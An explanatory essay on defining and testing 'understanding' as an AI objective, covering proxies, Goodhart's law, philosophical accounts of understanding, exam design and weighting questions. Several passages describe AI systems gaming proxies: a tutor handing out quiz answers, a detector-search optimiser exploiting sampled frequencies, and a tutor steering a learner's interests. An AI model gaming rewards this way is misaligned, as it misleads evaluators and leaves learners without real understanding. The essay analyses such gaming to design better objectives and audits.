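# Specifying and measuring understanding as an objective for AI systems

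## What it means to give a system the goal of understanding

Understanding is a connected grasp of a subject that lets its holder explain it, draw inferences and handle new cases. Elon Musk and David Shapiro, among others, have each proposed it as a guiding aim for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Proposals differ in whether they concern the AI system's own understanding or the understanding people gain with its help. Either way, the goal needs a definition that developers can build towards and evaluators can check. This is hard because a system can produce many correct answers without anyone understanding more than before.

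A search for better gravitational-wave detectors produced designs without explaining how they work. These detectors pick up ripples in spacetime by comparing laser light from two kilometre-scale arms. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a program, Urania, to search for new arrangements of lasers and mirrors, scoring each one with a physics simulator. After roughly 1.5 million processor-hours, they had at least 50 layouts that beat a planned next-generation design, LIGO Voyager, in simulation, even after they tuned Voyager's settings for each frequency range. The team worked out the physics of three layouts by removing the parts that made no difference to sensitivity and tracing light and signal through the rest. In the layout meant for supernovae, they found a new generalisation of a known amplifying effect. They put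 the whole collection online for other physicists to study. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, later replaced the slow simulator with a neural network and found, within hours, better designs than the optimiser reached in five days. This faster search does not shorten the work of explaining a design.

In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write short Python programs, each covering a whole family of quantum-optics experiments. The model receives the first three quantum states in a family and has to produce code that gives the right setup for any size N, much as a few lines of code can draw a polygon with any number of sides. It succeeded for 6 of 20 families, including two for which nobody had known a general rule. A physicist who reads the code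 can see which building block repeats as the experiment grows, and can use that to explain why the setup works. Readable code doesn't guarantee that she will grasp the rule, so finding out whether she has would require testing her.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an extreme version of the detector case, an oracle that answers every question correctly but gives no reasons. People would and should use its answers, but nobody could explain, for example, why a vaccine works, or continue the work if the oracle disappeared. They call a finding *verified* once methods that the community accepts have confirmed it, and *understood* only once members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. In the autumn of 2026, mathematicians were debating the same gap between verification and understanding in AI-generated proofs.

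### Objectives, proxies and gaming

Five terms recur whenever someone tries to specify understanding as a goal for an AI system. The examples below all use the same imaginary program, which tutors a pupil in fractions.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What developers build, train or instruct a system to bring about | The pupil understands fractions |
| Proxy | A measurable quantity that stands in for what people actually want | The pupil's score on a ten-question quiz |
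| Reward | The number that a training procedure gives a system for its output, and that training pushes up | One point for each quiz question the pupil gets right after a lesson |
| Gaming | Raising the proxy without raising what it stands for | The program tells the pupil the ten answers |
| Goodhart's law | A measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure | Quiz scores tracked pupils' grasp of fractions until training began to reward them |

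A system can game a proxy without intending to. Krenn and colleagues encountered this in the detector search. They wanted sensitivity across a whole band of frequencies, but a simulator can compute it only at a finite number of points, so they used sensitivity at those points as the proxy. When they used fewer than 100 points, Urania produced designs with very narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies.

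*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a formal version. For an input $x$ and an output $y$, $r^*(x,y)$ is the true value of the output, which nobody observes directly, and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ is the proxy used in training. The proxy is misspecified when it doesn't preserve the order in which $r^*$ ranks outputs. Reward hacking, in the strict sense, begins when increasing $\tilde{r}$ lowers the expected value of $r^*$. The tutoring program that hands out answers may never reach that point, since the pupil could learn nothing without losing any understanding. It is still gaming in the table's wider sense, which is the useful one for a goal like understanding because a lesson that teaches nothing has failed.

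*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) collects studies which find that the gap between proxy and true value widens as a system optimises harder. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that when a proxy omits something that matters, optimisation can sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain in the proxy. It adds that nobody can tell in advance where the damage will start, because the true goal has no complete mathematical expression. The detector search suggests that people can sometimes repair an omission once they notice it. However, the physicists in that search could write down what they wanted, whereas nobody has a formula for a pupil's grasp of fractions.

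### Whose understanding

An instruction to increase understanding does not specify whose understanding should increase. The goal may be for the AI system, a person, or a community to understand more, and progress on one does not necessarily lead to progress on the others.

In chess, for example, Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself. Whatever grasp of chess it had was encoded in the numerical states of its network, which players could not read. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract some of it. They searched the network for patterns that correspond to strategic concepts, and kept those that a second AI agent could learn and that carried information absent from human games. They then gave four top grandmasters chess positions based on these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves,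 the grandmasters were better at finding the moves it preferred.

If that analysis is right, the program had used the concepts for years before any player knew them. The study then brought four grandmasters closer to understanding them. The wider chess community would benefit only after those four had taught and written about the ideas and other players had debated them. The study also shows how readily one recipient of understanding is used as a proxy for another. It used success with a second AI agent to filter what people might learn, and treated agreement with AlphaZero's moves as the main sign that they had learned it. Because a player can pick the right move for a poor reason, it helps that the grandmasters' comments also suggested they appreciated the plans.

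Whether AlphaZero understands chess is a separate dispute. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) described AI as a possible microscope, source of inspiration or "agent of understanding", and held that no system had yet filled the last role. One of their conditions for that role, as *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) reports, is that the system can transfer its understanding to a human expert. This condition makes the machine's understanding depend, by definition, on a person's. The 2023 paper leaves open whether a machine must understand anything itself to help people understand. The detector search suggests that it need not, since physicists learned something from three of the layouts and there is little reason to think Urania understands optics.

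Heidari and Mohseni hold that a community can understand a field even if no member grasps all of it, as long as the understanding is spread among people who can check and contest claims and who pass that ability on to newcomers. A generation of experts who trained no successors would not meet this condition, however much each of them knew. They also consider the objection that capable AI systems might count as members of the community, so that whatever the systems understand, the community understands. They answer that science serves human ends, and that understanding serves those ends only when humans hold it. Someone who rejects that premise will define the community differently, which will also change the reward and the tests.

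### Recipient, object and purpose

*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026), a paper from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, proposes that engineers write human understanding into a system's requirements from the outset. They would first specify who should understand (the recipient), what they should understand (the object) and what for (the purpose). How much understanding is enough depends on all three. A materials scientist and a community representative can both understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities without being able to do each other's jobs. Truth does not depend on the recipient or purpose, so an explanation can satisfy its recipient and still be false.

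A full requirement also states how deep the understanding must be, what aids the recipient may use, what evidence would show success, the budget, and who may revise the requirement. "Operators should understand the storage system" is therefore incomplete. A usable version would require an operator, using approved records, to interpret an unfamiliar operating condition, identify the relevant limit, and justify calling in a specialist. A responsible assessor would agree on the criteria for judging this beforehand.

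Zhu and colleagues sort the purposes into four rationales:

- *Reflective agency* concerns what to pursue. Somebody who understands where different careers would lead may change her mind about which goals she has.
- *Effective action* concerns reaching a goal that people have already accepted. An engineer who understands why an AI-generated program fails can repair it.
- *Collective governance* concerns choices that people make together. Community representatives need to understand who benefits from a public investment and who bears the risks.
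- *Epistemic value* is the worth of understanding for its own sake, as when a person studies an AI-generated proof out of curiosity.

One requirement can serve several of these, and Zhu and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete. The choice matters because it changes what counts as success. The engineer has to find the fault. The representative succeeds if she can explain the trade-off and fairly describe an opposing view, whichever way she votes, while the curious reader may not need a test.

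People usually argue that humans need to understand AI output so they can catch errors, a reason that falls under effective action. Zhu and colleagues ask what reasons remain when an AI system produces and checks results more reliably without human help than with it. They answer that people will still be curious, and will still have to work out what they want and settle shared priorities. Understanding is a state of the person or group that has it, so even a very capable machine cannot supply it just by having an explanation.

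This is persuasive for curiosity but less obviously so for preferences, because people might skip reflecting if a system could predict what they would choose after full reflection. Heidari and Mohseni, who also assume an AI that outperforms human researchers, reply that software that could forecast an election's winner with certainty would not replace the vote, because the result draws its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. This reply works better for collective choices than for private ones, since someone who lets a reliable adviser pick her pension plan gives up some understanding but doesn't deny anyone else a say.

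Money that a funder spends on explaining a drug that already works can't be spent on finding the next one, and Heidari and Mohseni concede that their replies do not remove this cost. They would let doctors use a treatment that has passed clinical trials before anyone can explain it, as long as the scientific record labels it as not yet understood. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without knowing how it worked, and they still use lithium that way. Zhu and colleagues also give understanding a limited budget. The arguments give good reason to think that understanding keeps some value even when it is not needed to catch errors, but they do not show how to weigh that value against lives, money or speed.

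There is also no evidence yet that designing for understanding produces more of it. Zhu and colleagues work through two hypothetical cases. In the first, an energy-storage material has passed its tests, and two accounts of how it degrades fit the records equally well. Scientists look for an observation that would distinguish them, while the material stays in use as before. In the second, residents compare local energy plans and may come to care more about preserving land, even though the forecasts don't change. The cases illustrate what a designer might do differently, but they provide no measurements, since no recipients took part and no system ran. Zhu and colleagues also judged their own designs, which they acknowledge as a source of bias.

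### What remains to decide

A designer who has named a recipient, an object and a purpose still has most of the specification to write. She has to decide what state counts as understanding. A physicist may be able to predict how a detector layout will perform without being able to explain why, and the designer has to specify whether that is enough. She also has to decide which truths count, because nobody can explain 50 layouts at once. Heidari and Mohseni would begin with findings whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse, and with those on which many other findings depend. Finally, she needs a test that distinguishes understanding from recitation, so at least some of the problems must differ from those the recipient practised.

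The developer must then decide whether to train the system on the test result itself, for example by setting the person an exam, as Stuart Armstrong has proposed, or to use the test only for evaluation. Training on the exam result rewards the system for improving the person's understanding and equally for exploiting any flaw in the exam, so the specification needs to include an audit. For a detector, an auditor can compute the sensitivity at frequencies between those the search sampled, which will reveal a narrow resonance. For a person, the auditor needs questions the system had no chance to prepare her for, a marker with no stake in the result, and a repeat test some weeks later, when she has had time to forget answers she only memorised.

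## Choosing what counts as understanding

"Understanding" can refer to several states of mind, and a test for one of them may not detect another. Philosophers have spent the past few decades distinguishing these states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* survey most of that debate.

A designer can rule out the mere feeling of understanding. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel warned in the 1960s that a bad explanation can satisfy the person who asked for it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives conspiracy theories as an example. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling and the understanding can each occur without the other. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, people often think they know how a helicopter gets off the ground or how pedals drive a bicycle, but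 then explain it badly. A survey that asks users whether they understood an answer therefore doesn't measure whether they did.

### Four candidate states

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard describes a family whose house has burned down. The fire chief tells the young son that faulty wiring caused the fire, and the boy believes him.

The boy has a *true belief* about the cause. An examiner can test for true belief just by asking what caused the fire and marking the answer, so a lucky guess would pass.

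*Knowledge* excludes the guess, because a belief counts as knowledge only if it has the right kind of origin, such as good evidence or a reliable source. The examiner now also has to check where the answer came from. The boy still passes, since a fire chief is a reliable source on fires.

Pritchard denies that the boy *understands why* the house burned down, because the boy has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. To test for this understanding, the examiner would have to ask how the cause led to the effect. Bradford Skow makes the same point with litmus paper. Someone can know that the paper turned red because it touched acid without knowing why acid has that effect.

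People also *understand a whole subject*, such as electrical safety or the American Civil War. Jonathan Kvanvig, who wrote an influential 2003 book on the topic, holds that this means grasping how the pieces of information about a subject explain and support one another. A student may know every fact in a textbook and still lack this grasp. A test of this understanding has to sample the subject widely and include questions about the connections between facts as well as the facts themselves.

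The target state affects how an AI tutor would behave in training. If the reward depends on true belief, the tutor only has to get the boy to repeat "faulty wiring", but if it depends on understanding why, the tutor has to teach him something about electricity and heat.

### Knowledge or ability

Some philosophers think Pritchard draws the line between knowledge and understanding in the wrong place. In *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, Grimm defends Aristotle's idea that to understand why something happened is to know its cause. He argues that people can know a cause either by assenting to a sentence that names it or by grasping how the effect depends on it. In Pritchard's example, the boy can repeat the chief's sentence to his friends if he only assents to it, but if he grasps the connection, he also sees that the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. Similarly,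 someone who trusts a calculator knows that 207 + 86 = 293 but may not see why the sum could not be anything else.

Pritchard could reply that even then the boy can't say what about the wiring started the fire. For Grimm, this shows only that the chief understands more than the boy. A cook understands that her eyes are watering because she is chopping onions. A chemist who can name the sulphur compounds responsible understands why better, and can predict that another vegetable containing them would have the same effect. If the cook's ignorance of chemistry disqualified her, the chemist's ignorance of some deeper physics might disqualify him too, and people would understand very little of what they think they understand.

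Grimm also doubts that anyone can accept a "because" sentence without grasping something of the connection between cause and effect. A child who only repeats the chief's words may not believe what they mean, and then he doesn't know the cause either. If so, a correct answer repeated in someone else's words is weak evidence even of knowledge.

Kareem Khalifa also treats understanding as a form of knowledge, namely knowledge of a correct explanation. He accepts that understanding involves abilities but calls them "especially unspecial", since scientists use the same ones whenever they test rival explanations and drop those that fail. A test based on Khalifa's account would offer the boy faulty wiring, a lightning strike and a stray cigarette as possible causes, and ask which one the evidence supports.

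Alison Hills argues that understanding why requires a set of abilities that a person can lack even when she knows the reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six. Somebody who understands why a thing is so can:

- follow another person's explanation of it;
- explain it in her own words;
- infer the conclusion from the reason;
- infer a similar conclusion from a similar reason;
- supply the right reason when she hears the conclusion;
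- supply the right reason when she hears a similar conclusion.

In Hills's example, a trusted authority tells someone that eating meat is wrong because modern farming makes animals suffer. If both claims are true, the listener may know them and still have no answer when a friend asks about fish, or about animals raised in better conditions. Hills accepts that people have these abilities to different degrees and that some cases may require others.

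Christoph Kelp objects that an omniscient being could know everything, including what follows from what, without ever drawing an inference. It would seem to understand everything without using any of these abilities. A defender of the ability account can deny that such a being understands anything. The dispute matters little to an examiner, who cannot credit understanding to a recipient that never responds.

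The philosopher James Woodward ties explanation to questions about what would happen if things were different. Someone who understands a house fire caused by faulty wiring can say that new wiring would have prevented it and that a different colour of paint in the kitchen would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a map of causes, in which arrows connect quantities that can vary. Someone who understands the system can imagine changing one quantity and work out which others would change as a result. A test designer with such a map can write items by altering each quantity in turn. She should include changes that have no effect, because otherwise a learner who assumes that everything matters will score too well.

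On de Regt's account, as Grimm reports it, a person understands a theory if she can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. De Regt calls a theory *intelligible* to people who can use it in this way. An examiner could test this by asking whether a quantity will rise or fall, without letting the student calculate the answer. A student who gets the right numbers by putting values into a formula might fail this test.

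The accounts disagree more about what understanding is than about how to test for it. Petkov observes in *The Degrees of Understanding and the Inferential Component of Understanding* that philosophers have come to agree that understanding involves drawing inferences. Grimm, who holds that understanding is knowledge, expects a person who understands something to be able to answer Woodward's what-if questions about it. A designer can therefore write much of the test before anyone settles what understanding is.

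A test of understanding should include both explanation and prediction, because either alone would miss some failures. The simulator in the gravitational-wave detector search would do very well on what-if questions about a layout, but it could not explain any of the designs. A fluent speaker may explain a design in her own words and then wrongly predict what happens when someone removes a mirror.

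### Truth and useful falsehoods

Almost everyone agrees that understanding why something happened requires a true explanation. If a man blames an arsonist for a fire that faulty wiring caused, he doesn't understand why his house burned down. The dispute is about whether understanding a whole subject also requires truth, because scientists often understand subjects through models that are literally false. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, assumes that the molecules exert no long-range forces on one another. Baumberger notes that such idealised models are one reason some philosophers turned from knowledge, which has to be true, to understanding.

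Catherine Elgin concludes that people can understand a subject to some degree even when their central beliefs about it are false. A seven-year-old who believes humans descended from apes has grasped something about evolution, although biologists would say that humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not strictly an ape. Copernicus wrongly thought the Earth moves around the sun in a circle, but his theory was a major advance on the one it replaced. Elgin compares the gas law to a paint sample that differs slightly from the true shade but still shows a customer what the colour is like.

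Kvanvig holds that someone can understand a subject despite having false peripheral beliefs about it, but not false central ones. This excludes people with consistent delusions, who would otherwise count as understanding events that never happened. However, he then needs to explain which beliefs are central. His view also awkwardly implies that one false central belief prevents a person from understanding a large subject, even if all her other beliefs about it are true.

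Pritchard suggests that we can keep the demand for truth because scientists use the ideal gas law without believing it, and so hold no false belief about gases. A physicist who took the law literally would understand gases less well than her colleagues. Michael Strevens explains that the falsehood is harmless because setting the long-range forces to zero shows that they make no difference to the behaviour the physicist wants to explain. These replies work for the gas law, which teachers present as an idealisation, but less well for Copernicus and the child, who believed what they said.

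Both extremes make bad objectives. If the reward penalises every falsehood, a tutor will avoid the gas law and may give a seven-year-old an account of human ancestry that she can't follow. If the reward depends only on coherence, a conspiracy theory can get the maximum reward. The philosopher Wayne Riggs uses "intelligibility" to mean seeing how ideas fit together, whether or not they are true, while de Regt uses the word in a different sense.

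The designer can avoid both extremes by testing the simplification. An examiner can ask an older student which assumption of the gas law is false, why that doesn't matter in a given problem, and when it would. The examiner can compare the child's present belief with her previous one. "Humans came from apes" is closer to the truth than "humans have always existed", so a reward for improvement can credit the lesson without treating the sentence as correct.

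### Lucky understanding

Philosophers also disagree about whether a person can come to understand something by luck. Kvanvig imagines a woman reading a book about how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America. The book is full of errors, but her dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. Although few philosophers would say she knows any of this history, Kvanvig says she understands it as long as her beliefs are true and fit together and she has followed the evidence in front of her.

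Pritchard uses another version of the fire to distinguish two kinds of luck. In one case, the homeowner asks a man in a fire officer's costume, who makes up a cause and happens to be right. Pritchard denies that she understands why the house burned down. In the other case, she asks a real officer, but everybody else at the scene is wearing a costume and would have misled her. Pritchard thinks she does understand in this case, but lacks knowledge because she could so easily have asked an impostor. Grimm (2006) argues in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that the kind of luck that destroys knowledge also destroys understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments on how ordinary people use the word "understanding" have given mixed results.

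Someone who learns from an AI system could be in either position. A system that invents an explanation that happens to be right is like the man in costume. A reliable system that the user could just as easily have passed over for one of several unreliable ones is like the real officer. The user might answer every question correctly in both cases, so no test of the user will reveal the difference.

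If luck matters, the evaluator has to examine the source, for example by checking a large sample of the system's explanations. This is useful in practice whichever philosopher is right, because a system that was right by luck will probably mislead someone later. A designer can make reliability a separate requirement without changing the definition of understanding.

In a related case from Finnur Dellsén, a driver works out correctly how her engine runs, then hears misleading evidence that the person who taught her is unreliable. The evidence may cast doubt on whether she knows how the engine runs, but Dellsén thinks she still understands it. An examiner who takes this view would grade her account of the engine and ignore how confident she is in it.

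### Passing understanding on

A traveller can pass on the knowledge that the next train arrives at 4:15 by saying so. Myles Burnyeat, a historian of philosophy, argued that understanding isn't passed on this way. A teacher may explain type 2 diabetes perfectly to a class without any of the students understanding it as she does. Linda Zagzebski's explanation is that each person has to grasp it for herself. Hills argues that understanding is an ability, and people can't usually pass on an ability by describing it.

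Other philosophers think that this exaggerates the difficulty. When somebody arrives late and says "traffic", the person who was waiting understands immediately because she already knows that traffic delays journeys. Kenneth Boyd generalises from such cases and holds that telling can transmit understanding whenever the listener has the right concepts. He also points out that people can pass on knowledge even though nobody can believe something on another person's behalf.

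Both sides agree that success depends on what the listener can already do, so a system cannot assume that a person understands just because it has given her a correct explanation. On Boyd's view, the system first has to find out which concepts she has and supply the missing ones. If Hills is right, she will usually also need to practice by working through cases and drawing her own conclusions. The chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero by studying positions and the program's moves, which fits Hills's view.

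This dispute matters more for moral questions. Many people find it odd to accept on somebody else's word that eating meat is wrong, even if they would trust the same person about trains. Hills suggests that people want understanding from moral inquiry, which deferring to an expert does not provide. A designer who agrees would reward a system for helping people work through the reasons rather than for getting them to adopt correct moral conclusions, even if they end up disagreeing with the system.

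### More and less understanding

An objective to increase understanding needs more than a yes-or-no definition, because it must be possible to say that a person understands more than she did before, or more than somebody else. Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, starts with the minimum needed to understand something, adds a principle for comparing two people's understanding, and derives the other degrees from these. In earlier work he measured understanding by how close a person comes to the benefits of knowing a good and correct explanation. Grimm's account suggests a simpler comparison, in which the person who can answer more what-if questions understands more.

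Kelp's *Understanding Phenomena* defines a person's degree of understanding by how close she comes to maximal understanding, which is knowledge that covers everything about a phenomenon and is as well connected as possible. Knowledge is well connected when a person's reasons for her beliefs match the way the facts explain and support one another. For example, one student may believe that the highest tides come at new and full moon because she read it in a timetable. Another may have worked it out from the fact that the sun and moon then pull along the same line. They hold the same true belief, but only the second student's reason matches the explanation.

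Kelp adds a threshold that varies with the context. People say without qualification that someone understands a subject when she is close enough to maximum understanding to be likely to succeed at the tasks the context sets, provided she has the necessary skills. A beginner in history can therefore count as understanding the Civil War in a school classroom but not among specialists. Zhu and colleagues likewise let the recipient and purpose determine how much understanding is enough. A training reward may need only a comparison between more and less understanding, but a requirement for releasing a system also needs the threshold.

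Dellsén's *Beyond Explanation* defines understanding in terms of models rather than knowledge. Someone understands a phenomenon if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of its place in a network of dependence relations, and her degree of understanding is proportional to the model's accuracy and comprehensiveness. Because accuracy comes in degrees, this definition accommodates approximations such as the ideal gas law more easily than Kelp's does. It also allows for understanding without an explanation. A physicist who grasps which mirrors a detector's sensitivity depends on would get some credit, even if she can't yet say why the layout works.

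Dellsén's definition suggests scoring a learner by comparing their map of a subject with an expert's. Suppose the expert's map has 20 links. Ana draws 10, all of them correct. Ben draws 16, of which 12 are correct. Ana's map is more accurate and Ben's is more comprehensive, so the designer has to decide how heavily to penalize errors before a reward can rank them. If there is no penalty, a tutor can raise the score by encouraging learners to link every idea to every other.

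A single score is harder to interpret when the recipient is an AI system. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts people, who mostly progress smoothly from beginner to expert, with systems that can solve research-level mathematics but have wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. When a person solves a hard problem, an evaluator can usually assume that they could solve the easy ones, but with an AI system the evaluator has to test the easy ones too and report those results separately.

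Nguyen also says that many disputes over whether AI systems understand arise because people use different criteria. Some people look only at performance, while others require a certain kind of internal organisation, or a connection to the world through perception and action. Hills's and Woodward's tests measure performance, so a system that passes them all will persuade only some critics. Someone who wants an AI system itself to understand has to state which criterion applies before seeing the results.

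### One subject, several tests

Pritchard uses the tides to show how knowledge of a cause can fall short of understanding. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows why they happen, but Pritchard expects her to keep asking questions until she sees how the moon's pull produces them. When she stops asking, an examiner can't conclude that she understands, because she may only feel that she does.

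The table turns each account into an item about the tides. Each item works only if the recipient has not rehearsed it.

| Account | What the examiner checks | Example item |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | The answer is correct | What is the main cause of the tides? |
| Knowledge | The answer is correct and has a sound basis | How did you find that out, and why do you trust the source? |
| Knowledge of a correct explanation (Khalifa) | The recipient can choose between rival explanations | A friend says that the wind causes the tides. What evidence would show which of you is right? |
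| Abilities (Hills) | The recipient can explain, infer and handle similar cases | Explain in your own words how the moon raises the sea. Would you expect tides on another planet with an ocean and a large moon? |
| What-if questions (Woodward, Grimm) | The recipient can say what a change would and would not affect | What would happen to the tides if the moon were further away? What if it were the same size and weight but black? |
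| Intelligibility (de Regt) | The recipient can see what a theory implies without calculating | The sun's gravity also pulls on the sea. Without doing any sums, say when in the month the tides should be highest. |
| Understanding through simplified models (Elgin) | The recipient can use a false model and knows its limits | A simple model assumes that water covers the whole Earth. What does it explain, and when would it mislead a harbour master? |
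| Well-connected knowledge (Kelp) | The recipient's reasons match the real explanations | You say that the tides are highest at new moon. What makes you think so? |
| Model of dependence (Dellsén) | The recipient's map of the subject is accurate and comprehensive | Draw everything that the height of the tide in this harbour depends on, with arrows to show what affects what. |

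## Deciding which understanding is worth more

An objective to increase understanding must weight each piece of understanding by its worth. Otherwise, a system can raise its score by teaching whatever is easiest to teach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes someone who measures every grain of sand on a beach, and someone who memorises a foreign phone book but can't use a telephone. Both acquire many true beliefs that serve no purpose. If an AI tutor earned one point for each true belief it taught, training would push it towards teaching such useless facts.

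Philosophers discuss these cases as the problem of trivial truths. The cases challenge *veritism*, which Alvin Goldman defends. Veritism holds that only having true beliefs and avoiding false ones matter for their own sake in inquiry. Michael DePaul compares the beliefs that make up a well-established scientific theory and all the evidence for it with an equal number of true and justified beliefs about simple sums and passing thoughts. If truth were all that mattered, the two collections would be equally good. DePaul expects most people to think the theory is better, and concludes that something besides truth matters.

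One response is that every truth has some value, which other considerations can outweigh. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, asks whether someone who turns down an evening memorising the phone book for Topeka, Kansas, has missed an opportunity. Even if she has missed a tiny one, the response makes a bad scoring rule, because tiny values add up. Suppose a phone number is worth a thousandth of an explanation of the tides. A system that can teach 2,000 numbers in the time one explanation takes will score higher by teaching the numbers. A designer can prevent this by fixing the scope (the set of questions that defines the subject) in advance and giving those questions weights that sum to one, so that any weight given to phone numbers reduces the weight left for other questions.

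### How much truth a sentence holds

Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, argues that the problem comes from miscounting truths. The usual argument counts a sentence about the distance between two grains of sand and a sentence about how stars form from collapsing clouds of hydrogen as one truth each. But sentences differ in how much truth they contain. "Affan has a daughter and a son" contains more than "Affan has a daughter", so someone who would rather learn the first may simply want more truth.

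The word "and" is a poor guide to these differences. Bertrand Russell pointed out that "Socrates is dead" combines two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now. Treanor finds one, three or five truths in the sentence about sand, depending on whether we also count that each grain is a grain and that each exists. He compares counting sentences to measuring whisky in swigs.

If Treanor is right, the argument against veritism lacks a clear example of equal amounts of truth with unequal value. He doesn't show that the sentence about stars contains more truth, and he offers no measure that would show whether it does. Xingming Hu, who also defends the value of true belief, finds Treanor's criticism unconvincing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

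A designer can learn from Treanor not to count sentences, but she still needs another measure. Counting bits, the most familiar unit of information, gives the wrong ranking. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A ten-digit phone number carries about 33 bits if all digits are equally likely, while "the moon, not the wind, causes the tides" carries one bit to somebody who thought the two explanations equally likely.

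She could instead count how many other questions an answer helps with. The fact about the moon would then score well, since it helps explain when the tides are highest and whether other planets have them. But answers about trivial subjects can also help with many questions. Someone who learns the positions of 1,000 grains of sand can work out all 499,500 distances between pairs and say which would change if one grain moved. That person would pass many tests of understanding, but hardly anyone needs to understand how the grains are arranged.

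### Interests and stakes

Berker (2013) notes in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions* that Goldman and William Alston restrict the goal to truths of interest or importance. Interest and importance can conflict. A woman who plans to walk across a tidal bay may love wading birds and find tide tables dull. If her interests set the weights, the system will teach her about birds, even though the tides matter more to her safety. A system could also raise its score by steering her interests towards whatever it teaches most easily, so a designer who uses this rule should record her interests before the lesson starts.

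A different rule is to weight each question by its practical stakes. The designer multiplies how likely the question is to matter to the recipient by how much harm a wrong answer would do. This puts the tide tables first. It also gives almost no weight to astronomy for someone who only wants to know how stars form, so it works better when the aim is effective action than when it is satisfying curiosity. Heidari and Mohseni's proposal to begin with findings whose failure would be damaging applies a similar rule to a whole scientific community.

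Stakes should determine how much a question counts, but not which answer is right. A hiker who has to jump a ravine to reach safety may do better if she falsely believes the jump is easy, because the truth could frighten her into staying put. A system that valued beliefs only by their results would teach her that it is easy. If stakes are used to weight accuracy instead, whether she can make the jump matters a great deal, and the system earns credit only if she gets it right.

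The walk across the bay shows how much the weights can change. Suppose Plan A is a general lesson about the bay and Plan B concentrates on crossing safely. For each question $i$, let $g_i$ be the rise in the probability that the walker answers correctly, and let $w_i$ be the weight. The score of a plan is

$$S=\sum_i w_i g_i.$$

The numbers below are invented.

| Question | Gain, Plan A | Gain, Plan B | Equal weight | Stake-based weight |
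|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why does the moon raise the tides? | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| Why does the sand form ripples? | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| Why do the birds feed at low tide? | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| Why does the main channel move over the years? | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| If she sets off an hour late, will the water cut her off? | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With equal weights, Plan A scores 0.50 and Plan B scores 0.22. With stake-based weights, Plan A scores 0.15 and Plan B scores 0.64. If the other four questions share the remaining weight equally, the plans tie when the last question carries 5/11 of the weight, or about 45%. The designer therefore only has to decide whether getting cut off by the tide deserves more than that, without defending 0.9 exactly.

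Equal weights aren't neutral either. Suppose the designer splits the last question into four, about setting off late, walking slowly, a strong wind and a wrong turning, and each plan has the same effect on all four as it had on the original. With equal weights on the resulting eight questions, Plan A scores 0.35 and Plan B scores 0.40, so Plan B wins although neither lesson has changed. Treanor's point about sentences also applies to exam questions, because dividing a topic more finely gives it more weight.

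### What knowledge adds to a true belief

Weights rank questions, but a designer also has to compare different ways of getting the same question right. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates observes that a true belief about the road to Larissa will get a traveller there just as well as knowledge will. Linda Zagzebski makes a similar point with coffee. A good cup is no better for having come from a machine that reliably makes good coffee. Kvanvig calls this the swamping problem, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of a reliable source. The argument runs as follows:

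1. Knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable source.
2. A reliable source is valuable only because it tends to produce true beliefs.
3. If a feature is valuable only as a means to some good, it adds no value to a thing that already has that good.
4. A true belief already has the good in question, which is truth.
5. Therefore, a reliable source adds no value to a true belief, and knowledge is worth no more than true belief.

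In the abstract of *The Swamping Problem Redux*, Kvanvig says the problem arises because value isn't always additive, so combining two valuable things may not produce something better than either.

Philosophers have attacked each of the first three premises. Zagzebski rejects the first because she thinks knowing includes how a person reached the truth, much as people judge an act partly by its motive. Plato's own answer challenges the second. He says knowledge ties a belief down, so a traveller who knows the way is less likely to turn back when the road seems to bend in the wrong direction. J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis argue against the third. By the same reasoning, they say, a reliable source adds nothing to a false belief either, because the truth it was supposed to deliver is missing. Good grounds would then never make any belief better, which few people accept.

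Designers can use the third premise as a warning against rewarding the same thing twice. If a designer wants only a correct answer today, she should not give a tutor one point because the answer is true and another because its source is reliable. If she also cares about next month's questions, she has reason to check the source, because a pupil who relies on a reliable one will probably get more of them right. She could also wait until next month and test the pupil on those questions.

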